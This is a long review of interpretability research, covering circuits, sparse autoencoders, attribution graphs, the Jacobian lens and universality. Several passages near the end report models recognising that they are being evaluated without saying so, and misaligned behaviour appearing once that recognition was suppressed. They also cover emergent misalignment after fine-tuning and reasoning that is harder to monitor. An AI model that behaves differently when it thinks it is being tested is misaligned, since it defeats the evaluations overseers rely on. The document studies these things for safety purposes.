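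The router may account for part of the apparent selectivity of expert neurons. If it sends an expert mostly chemistry, that expert's neurons will seem to specialise in chemistry even if they would also respond to other things. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has run that check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, in which the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

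The study did not examine what any neuron responds to, so it does not show that the neurons lack meaning, and its title goes further than its measurements. A labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% is due to follow. The study does show that a large model would be hard to follow even if its parts were meaningful. A person reading the names of 286,000 active neurons at one per second would need more than three days for a single token.

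The choice of text also matters. Researchers study the inside of a model partly to predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations, where descriptions that work on familiar text may fail. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents the Goodfire results rest on, and proposes trying the methods on gibberish, on prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, and on patterns the model must learn from the prompt itself. A description that correctly predicts a neuron's activity on such text would be much better evidence than one that works on ordinary web pages.

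### Superposition in the residual stream

The two accounts may both be right about different parts of the model. Linda Linsefors, who has worked on toy models of computation in superposition, expects something like it in the residual stream of a well-trained transformer but not in its MLP neurons. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026) gives as her main reason that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. Compression is also much more necessary in the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons across 32 layers, all writing to a 4,096-dimensional residual stream. Linsefors also cites a method for splitting a model's weights into components, which found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons, whereas one would expect more if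 the MLPs computed in superposition.

Her view fits Elhage and colleagues' toy model, in which the compressed layer had no activation function. It would also explain how neurons could each respond mostly to related things in models that store far more features than their residual streams have dimensions. But her first reason is a judgement about drawbacks, and Hänni and colleagues' construction shows that a network can sometimes keep these small. Her last reason depends on how many components the method misses.

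Superposition in the residual stream would still make the connections between clean neurons hard to read. If one neuron writes in a direction that overlaps with the direction another reads from, the weights connect them even if they are never active together. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. In earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers found that many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens. Someone who read only the weights would mistake these connections for part of the computation. Turner and colleagues, writing two months before Cammarata's essay, also assumed that the neurons themselves are polysemantic.

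### What both sides accept

Both sides in this dispute believe that parts of a network have meaning, though people who train dictionaries look for it in directions and people who study neurons look for it in individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues already accepted in 2022 that some neurons correspond cleanly to features, though they thought this was rare in large language models. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. None of them defends Besold and Uckelman's claim that any match with human concepts is accidental or misleading.

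They disagree about how many neurons need more than a short description, and about whether researchers have to train a second network before they can begin. Much of what remains unexplained is weak activations, which are harder to describe than strong ones, and removing most of them at once slightly worsens the network's performance. Cammarata himself leaves open how much combinations of neurons matter. A layer of well-labelled neurons can still carry out a computation that nobody understands. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

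## How much of a large language model's computation can be traced?

Hilton's estimate is about a whole model, but researchers can follow some individual computations much further, in a few cases from the words of a prompt to the word the model produces. These traces test the claim that networks are too complex to follow, because researchers can use them to predict the effect of changing an intermediate step.

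### A circuit in GPT-2

Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Using patching and ablation, they found that the model's attention heads reach it in three main steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads look back to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat.
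2. Other heads carry this information to the last word, "to", and make later heads pay less attention to "John".
3. Those later heads, called name movers, attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the other heads with averages that carried no information about which name was the repeat. In the intact model, the right name scored on average 3.56 higher than the wrong one. With only the circuit working normally, the difference was 3.10, or 87% as large.

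Some results were unexpected. A few heads lower the correct name's score. When the researchers removed the name movers, the difference between the scores fell by only about 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Anyone relying on that ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

People can follow how GPT-2 small does this task, at least if following it means having a short description that correctly predicts the effects of changes. But the task covers only one kind of sentence, which the researchers generated from templates, and they left the MLPs running without explaining them.

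### Dictionaries for larger models

Larger models have far more parts, and many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to describe these models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in photographs and in text in several languages. When the researchers held the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

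On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The dictionaries were also missing features. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model had.

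The share of variance an autoencoder reconstructs is a poor guide to how much is missing, because a model may depend heavily on a weak signal. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

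Even a perfect dictionary for one layer would only list the values at one point in the computation. It would not show which earlier features produced those values or how later layers use them.

### How circuit tracing works

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method for finding these connections. Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues described it in *Circuit Tracing*, and a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method has six steps:

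1. Train a transcoder to reproduce what the model's MLP layers do. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and adds to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
2. Run the original model on one prompt, and save its attention patterns and the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's version.
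3. Build a copy of the model for this prompt, with the transcoder in place of the MLPs. Keep the saved attention patterns fixed, and add the saved differences back in as "error nodes" so that the copy gives exactly the original output.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. The result is an attribution graph, with features as its nodes and their contributions as its links.
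5. Remove the nodes and links that contribute little to the answer, and group features with similar meanings.
6. Change some of the features in the original model, and see whether the later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

Step 4 is simple because step 3 has removed most of the nonlinearity between features. With attention fixed, the input to a later feature t is a plain sum,

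input to t = Σ aₛ wₛₜ + a constant,

where aₛ is the activation of an earlier feature s and wₛₜ is the total weight connecting them on this prompt. Suppose a feature that makes the model more likely to write "Austin" receives an input of 10. The graph might attribute 4 of this to features for Texas, 3 to features that favour naming a capital, 1 to features for Dallas and 2 to error nodes. A researcher would then know where four fifths of the input came from.

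An ordinary sparse autoencoder would be less convenient for tracing computation because it describes activations without replacing the computation between them. A path from one feature to another would still run through the original MLPs, where thousands of neurons combine nonlinearly.

### From Dallas to Austin

In one of the companion paper's examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might instead have learned that "Dallas" and "capital" together usually go with "Austin", which would produce the same output without using the state.

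The attribution graph contains both routes. In the main one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for "capital" and "state" activate a group that makes the model more likely to name a capital. Both groups feed into features that favour the word "Austin". A weaker route runs from Dallas to "Austin" without passing through Texas.

The researchers then tested the links one at a time. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas and "Austin" features became less active, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the features for naming a capital and for "Austin" weakened, but the Texas features hardly changed. These results are consistent with a graph in which the state and the request for a capital are processed separately before being combined.

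In the strongest test, the researchers replaced the intermediate step. They recorded the features for California from a similar prompt about Oakland and put them in place of the Texas features in the Dallas prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento". It answered "Atlanta" with features for Georgia, "Victoria" with features for British Columbia, and "Constantinople" with features for the Byzantine Empire, although places that are not American states sometimes required a stronger intervention.

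These swaps are evidence that the model has a general way of getting from a place to its capital, with the state as the input. So a model that stores many separate facts can retrieve some of them through a single mechanism.

### Sums and rhymes

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. One estimates the sum, and the other works out its last digit using a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. An estimate in the low nineties and a last digit of 5 together give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. A model's account of its reasoning can therefore be wrong even when the question is easy and the answer is right.

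In the poetry example, the model had to continue a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Features for the candidate rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The line it then wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They had expected no planning, because the model learned by predicting one token at a time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not plan every rhyme, or the transcoder may have missed some plans.

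### What the graphs leave out

The companion paper estimates that the method gave researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it presents its published cases as successes, not a random sample. Even in these cases, the graphs capture only part of the computation. The prompts were usually only tens of words long, yet a person needed a few hours to understand each graph.

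Error nodes are one reason the graphs are incomplete. They correct the transcoder's mistakes so that the copy always gives the same output as the original model, but nobody knows what they represent. Without these corrections, the largest transcoder for a smaller model that the researchers used to develop the method chose the same next token as the original only about half the time.

Fixing the attention patterns is a more serious limitation, because on some prompts most of the computation consists of choosing which tokens to attend to. For example, if a multiple-choice question asks when the Second World War ended and option B is 1945, the graph shows that the answer "B" came from the token for option B. It does not show why the model attended to that option rather than the others, which is the part that most needs explaining. Wang and colleagues' circuit would be hard to recover this way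 for the same reason, since it mainly works by directing attention to "Mary".

Anthropic researchers later extended the method to attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath et al., 2025) breaks down the attention score between two tokens into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied multiple-choice questions on which harmful content in the options caused Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer incorrectly. Steering a single feature related to refusal raised the model's accuracy from 48.1% to 93%, though the experiment covered only one kind of mistake.

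Attribution graphs also leave out features that are inactive on the prompt. A model may give one answer partly because something has switched off the features for a different answer, and a graph of active features will not show this. Each graph describes only one prompt, so the Dallas graph does not show how often the model uses the same route on other prompts. The researchers had to run the swaps to find out.

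### Reading intermediate concepts

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a quicker way to see some of a model's intermediate steps. The lens converts a layer's activations into a ranked list of words.

An older tool, the logit lens, applies the model's final conversion from activations to words at an earlier layer. This works only if the earlier layer uses the same directions for the same concepts. Suppose that layer 30 represents "spider" along one direction and later layers convert this to another, which the output stage reads as "spider". The logit lens would read the first direction as whatever word the output stage happens to associate with it. The Jacobian lens corrects for the conversion. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated

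J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is the residual stream at that layer and h_final is the residual stream at the last one. The derivative measures how a small change at layer ℓ shifts the last layer, at the same token and at every later token. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts, so that it captures what an activation generally makes the model likely to write, now or later, and not just its effect in one sentence. To read an activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the normal output stage.

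When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens lists "spider" in the middle layers, although that word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the answer depends on "spider", the researchers measured how strongly the activations pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions and swapped the two values. For example, an activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant" would now have 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", with everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

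They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The swap produced the answer that matched the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The lens also gave independent evidence of planning in poetry. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", it listed "fight" before Sonnet 4.5 had begun the next line. Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

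Swaps of the intermediate concept, such as "spider" to "ant", took effect about 17% earlier in the model than direct swaps of the answer, such as 8 to 6. This suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer. Another possible explanation is that the "spider" direction simply overlaps with the direction for 8, so that swapping in "ant" brings some 6 with it, and the same doubt applies to the Texas experiment. But in that case, both kinds of swap should take effect at the same depth.

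The lens could still be reading a side effect while the real work happens elsewhere in the activations. To check this, the researchers built a second representation of each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply it in different ways. They split that representation into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder. The lens part typically explained only 10–15% of the variance. They then ran swaps on 90 questions:

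| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The lens part of the separate representation | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held fixed | 6% |

For these questions, the small part that people can read has most of the effect, but this can't be assumed of everything the model does. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model's answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed the word "Spanish" in both cases, but only the first task depended on it.

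The researchers also removed the ten most active lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. The widest removal reduced accuracy on the two-step questions almost to zero. It changed most predictions on ordinary text much less, and the model could still classify sentiment and answer many multiple-choice questions. The researchers compare the readable part to a "global workspace", a term from a theory of consciousness for information that many processes in the brain can use at once. The readable part accounts for no more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. Much of the remainder seems to handle things like grammar and bookkeeping, which the model needs to write a sentence.

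If the readable directions work as general inputs, the same swap should give the right result in many tasks. The researchers tested this with 16 kinds of question, such as the capital, language and continent of a country. Swaps between concepts succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. They worked best for countries and worst for number words. *Verbalizable Representations* gives two possible reasons for the failures with numbers: the model may handle small numbers by another route, or it may represent them in directions that the lens does not match.

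The lens is also limited to concepts that are single tokens, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. More importantly, it shows intermediate values but not how the model computes them. Researchers know from the spider example that the model gets from "spins webs" to "spider" and from "spider" to 8, but the lens doesn't identify the neurons or attention heads that carry out either step. It therefore gives a much less complete account than Wang and colleagues gave of GPT-2.

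Outside researchers have checked part of this work. Anthropic published commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, and by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who replicated some of the findings on an open model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the method has found something significant, whether or not it resembles a global workspace, and warns against reading too much into after-the-fact analysis.

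Within months, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) published an improved version in *Circuits Updates*, having found that some of the positions in the original average contributed very noisy measurements. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. It also works backwards through the layers by a different method and filters out spurious words. The lens still has one matrix per layer, and it reveals the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

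### Sentences instead of words

A list of single words cannot express a thought such as "this looks like a test". In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in ordinary text and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from that description. They trained the two together, rewarding more accurate reconstructions. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented that it was being evaluated, but its output did not mention this.

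The training does not directly reward true descriptions. A description could include a plausible but false sentence as long as the second model learned to ignore it, or the two models could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they confirmed their main findings from the audit with other methods. Such confirmation matters more here than for an attribution graph, because the description does not identify a particular part of the network to test.

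OpenAI has used feature dictionaries to explain a change in a model's behaviour. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on narrow sets of bad advice can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues compared the model's sparse autoencoder features before and after fine-tuning, and found that one feature, which responded to text by morally dubious characters, had become much more active. Increasing the feature's activity in the original model caused harmful answers, and reducing it in the fine-tuned model made them less common. The researchers identified this change without explaining how GPT-4o writes an answer.

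### Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods?

If a sparse autoencoder's dictionary has found the variables a model uses, researchers should be able to detect and control concepts with it. *AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu, Chris Potts and colleagues, compared methods for both tasks on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. One of the best ways to detect a concept in text was to take the difference between the model's average activations on texts with and without the concept, then measure how far a new activation points in that direction. The best way to make the model write about a concept was to ask it to in the prompt. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

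Part of the problem with steering was the choice of features. *AxBench* chose them using automatic labels, which describe the text that activates a feature. These labels may not reveal what a feature does, because a feature that responds to a concept may not make the model write about it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) instead chose features by their effect on the output and reported results two to three times better, which made autoencoders competitive with methods trained on labelled examples.

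Google DeepMind's interpretability team had similar results in March 2025. They trained classifiers to recognise harmful requests and tested them on unfamiliar attempts to get round a model's safeguards. They expected a classifier that used a few readable features from a sparse autoencoder to do better on these attempts, because it would be less affected by accidental patterns. It did worse than an ordinary linear classifier, which was trained on the raw activations and was almost perfect. The team then gave sparse autoencoders lower priority.

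These comparisons measure how useful the dictionaries are, which is different from how accurately they describe the model. A prompt can make a model write about bridges without revealing how the model represents them, and a classifier can detect harmful requests from a direction the model does not use. Still, if the dictionaries had cleanly identified the model's real variables, it would be surprising for them to perform worse than the other methods so often. The results fit the weaker view that dictionaries capture many real features but miss, split or mislabel others.

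By December 2025, the team had changed its aims more broadly. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues wrote that they had given up pursuing complete reverse engineering in favour of problems directly relevant to AI safety, and that the field's ambitious work had disappointed them. They list several obstacles:

- Dictionaries still reproduce activations with significant errors, and these show no sign of disappearing.
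- Superposition can spread features across layers.
- When researchers remove one part of a model, others may compensate, as the spare heads did in GPT-2.
- Models now write long chains of reasoning and use tools, so explaining one token explains very little of what they do.

The team reserves sparse autoencoders for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as a model's representation of whether it knows facts about a person. When researchers already know what they are looking for, the team recommends collecting examples of it and using a simpler method.

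Their main example is an Anthropic audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on existing tests, apparently because it had become better at recognising when it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The researchers' very incomplete understanding of the model was enough for this purpose.

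Nanda has been blunter elsewhere. Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with him describes the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability as "probably dead". But the team argues for changing direction partly because they want work that is useful within about ten years, and they accept that ambitious reverse engineering might succeed with more investment. One objection is that important discoveries often come from curiosity, before anyone knows how they will be used. Nanda and his colleagues think this might be true and want part of the field to keep working that way.

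Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of models, by decomposing them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year it has shifted towards work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction. Models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Recent incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets,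 have also created demand for investigating why a model acted as it did.

These reasons are about urgency, so the change does not mean Anthropic has found full decomposition impossible. Still, the two companies that invested most visibly in full decomposition now both prioritize narrower aims. Simpler tools are often enough for these aims. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that ordinary neurons can steer a model about as well as trained methods do, though they usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

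### What would it mean to understand 0.01% of a model?

*Media Monitor* reports that Hilton gave his estimate in response to Cammarata's essay, which he thought gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. He cannot have meant the share of parts that have accurate names, because 0.01% of the MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B would be about 46, and even the discouraging 1.7% from OpenAI's 2023 project is 170 times higher.

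The estimate is more plausible as a statement about how much of a model's ability people can explain. In *Formal Verification, Heuristic Explanations and Surprise Accounting* (2024), Hilton suggested judging an explanation by adding the information needed to state it to the surprise that remains in the model's behaviour for someone who knows the explanation. A good explanation makes this total much smaller than the surprise without it. By this standard, the label "Texas" is valuable only to the extent that it helps someone predict the model's behaviour, and an explanation as long as the list of weights has very little value.

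No published result measures how much of a large language model's computation can be traced, and the available percentages measure other things. The "about a quarter" reported for circuit tracing is the share of prompts on which researchers learned something, even if they explained only part of the answer. The 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet measures how well a dictionary copies one layer, and Gao and colleagues' comparison shows how much ability a model can lose when it runs on a seemingly good copy. The 70% for the Jacobian lens applies to two-step questions that the researchers wrote for the test.

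Researchers cannot safely extrapolate from the traced cases to the rest. They chose tasks such as naming capitals, adding numbers and rhyming partly because they could guess the intermediate steps. For much of what a model does, such as choosing between two equally grammatical ways to end a paragraph, nobody has a similar guess to test. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own systems work, and that this alarm is justified.

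The claim that networks are too complex to follow is therefore false for some computations in large models, but it still holds for large models as a whole. Nanda and colleagues note that AI agents can already carry out some interpretability investigations, so the hours a person needs for each graph may soon place less of a limit on how many computations researchers can trace. But a million correct graphs would be no easier to read than the network unless many of them shared a few mechanisms, as those for the questions about Texas, Georgia and British Columbia did.

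## If many models and many explanations fit equally well, is there one mechanism to find?

Mechanisms that many prompts share would be even more useful if other models shared them too, because researchers would not have to start again with each new model. An old observation from statistics is a reason to doubt that they do. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) describes a routine problem, finding the best linear equation that uses five of 30 available variables. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting equations usually have an error within 1% of the lowest. Only one variable appears in more than one of Breiman's three example equations, so each equation gives a different picture of which variables matter.

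Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four people give very different accounts of the same incident. He trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal error.

Researchers now call the near-best models the Rashomon set:

R = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

Here F is the class of models under consideration, L(f) is the error of model f, f* is the model in F with the lowest error, and ε is how far above that lowest error a model's error may be. If the best model is wrong 10% of the time and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in F that is wrong at most 11% of the time.

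A large Rashomon set is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn about the world from a model. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) takes such a set as a sign that a simple and accurate model exists, but notes that it also prevents statisticians from determining which model generated the data. A doctor can't learn which of 30 measurements help to cause a disease from one good equation when thousands of others fit equally well.

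Having many equally accurate models is a smaller problem for someone who wants to explain just one of them. Suppose a bank scores its customers with Breiman's first equation. Raising variable 12 by one unit then raises the score by 83.2, even though the other two equations leave that variable out. A rejected customer might still complain that an equally accurate equation would have accepted her. A true explanation of the model would not answer her complaint, because she is objecting to the bank's choice of model.

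### Equal test scores, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied how equally good models behave under new conditions. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but differ in ways that matter when they are used.

Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknown numbers: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the number of days that person stays infectious. At first almost everyone is susceptible, and infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so early data reveal only this difference. It equals 0.2 if β is 0.25 and D is 20, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. In the first case, each early patient infects five others, and the model predicts that almost half the population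 will be infected at the peak. In the second, each infects 1.4 others, and the predicted peak is below 5%. More early data of the same kind would do little to distinguish the two cases.

To test deep networks, D'Amour and colleagues repeated the same training with different random seeds, the numbers from which a computer generates its random choices. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They also took BiT, a larger network that had already learned from a much bigger set of images, and finished its training on ImageNet 30 times. Then they tested all the networks on corrupted photographs:

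| Photographs | ResNet-50: average accuracy | ResNet-50: standard deviation | BiT: average accuracy | BiT: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points | 86.2% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points | 55.5% | 0.8 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points | 46.2% | 1.9 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points | 51.5% | 0.8 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points | 72.3% | 0.2 points |

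The copies of ResNet-50 were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones. More data and a larger network raised accuracy but did not remove the variation.

Even on the ordinary photographs, where their accuracy was equal, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 16% of the images on average, because they made different mistakes. On ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings, they disagreed on 51%.

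In the language experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT from scratch five times, then trained each copy 20 separate times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 networks were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The researchers then tested them on sentences in which a pronoun could refer either to someone with a named profession, such as a doctor, or to someone else. Grammar determined the correct answer, but whether the pronoun was "he" or "she" could also influence a network. The correlation between this influence and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the networks, and was almost unrelated to their accuracy. Networks that came from the same copy of BERT tended to have similar correlations, so the first stage of training had already affected how much they would rely on gender.

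These results are a reason not to generalize from one copy of BERT to "what BERT does." Each copy may still have a definite mechanism. How much a copy relies on gender is a fact about its weights, and researchers can measure it.

The problem remains. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) examines it in medical imaging, where an earlier analysis estimated that 86% of papers on classification had more than a 5% chance of wrongly claiming to beat a rival method. That analysis did not account for variation between random seeds. Including this variation raises the amount of evidence a paper needs to support such a claim.

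### Do separately trained networks learn the same features?

*Zoom In* had proposed that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. This universality hypothesis predicts much more agreement than the experiments above might suggest. If it is correct, researchers could build something like a periodic table of circuits and use it to look up the parts of each new model. Otherwise, careful manual work on one network would be of little use for the next.

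Two networks can give the same outputs, follow the same steps, contain the same information or have individual parts that match. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) treats these as separate kinds of universality. Most early work looked for matching parts.

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks similar to AlexNet, starting from different random weights. All four were between 58.6% and 58.9% accurate on ImageNet. For each unit in one network, they looked for the unit in another whose activations correlated most strongly with its own across many photographs. Some units in the first layer had matches with correlations close to 1, while the best match for others had a correlation of about 0.3. Matches were best in the first layer and worst in the fourth.

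Two networks can represent the same information even when a unit in one has no counterpart in the other. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to represent human faces while another uses five. If each unit must have its own partner, one of the six will match poorly, although both networks may represent the same range of faces. Li and colleagues found that groups of units in different networks often covered the same subspace, meaning the same set of directions, but divided it differently.

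Gurnee and colleagues looked for matching neurons in five copies of GPT-2 that had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens and, in each of the other copies, found the neuron whose activations correlated most closely with it. They averaged these correlations and subtracted the average best correlation with random mixtures of neurons. They counted a neuron as universal if the difference was above 0.5.

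In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed, compared with about 4.2% in the small version. The universal neurons usually had a clear meaning. Some responded to a particular letter, others to the token after a comma or to medical text. One made the model less likely to write a number between 1700 and 2050, the range that covers most years. These neurons also tended to have large weights and to activate rarely.

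The low percentages depend partly on the cutoff, which Gurnee and colleagues admit has no principled basis. The measure also misses functions that a single neuron performs in one network and two neurons share in another. Even so, the conditions favoured finding universal neurons, since the networks differed only in their random seed. The researchers expected universal neurons to be the ones with a single meaning. If Cammarata is right that most neurons in language models have one main job, and this holds for GPT-2, then readable neurons are much more common than recurring ones. In that case, networks trained from different seeds must divide functions among their neurons in different but readable ways.

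*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* tracked such neurons through training in five models. They appeared early, and their number grew steadily, especially in the deeper layers. More than 80% of those present at one stage were still universal at the next, so the matches are not brief coincidences.

Whole layers of two networks can be alike even when their individual neurons differ. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared networks by which inputs each one treats as similar. Two networks would agree about a photograph of a beach if its nearest neighbours in both were the same photographs of harbours and islands. The researchers also compared language models with image networks by giving the language models captions. Better language models agreed more with the image networks, and Huh and colleagues argued that capable networks are converging on a shared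 representation of reality. The trend supports their hypothesis, but agreement reached only about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, which leaves room for large differences.

Evidence from current large models is less systematic. Anthropic swapped intermediate concepts, such as "ant" for "spider", in three Claude models. The swaps often worked, so researchers can read and change such concepts in all three models by the same method. The neurons or circuits behind the concepts may still differ, and all three models come from the same developer.

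### Two ways to add on a clock

Researchers can compare whole algorithms in small networks trained on mathematical tasks. One popular task is modular addition, which works like a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add on a clock with 59 numbers instead of 12. They compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights were all fixed at the same value.

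Both networks placed the numbers around circles, so that each number corresponded to an angle. The ordinary one then used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found in earlier work. It adds the two angles, using school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

This requires multiplying values that come from the two inputs, which attention can do. Zhong and colleagues call it the Clock algorithm.

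The version with fixed attention used the Pizza algorithm, which takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 11 and 5 all add up to 4, and their midpoints all lie on the straight line from 2 to 8. Every other answer also has a line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by identifying which line the midpoint is on. This requires only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute.

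The Pizza algorithm has a weakness. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line. The difference is visible in the scores that the two algorithms give to a possible answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks to zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite. The network also uses several circles with different spacings, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another.

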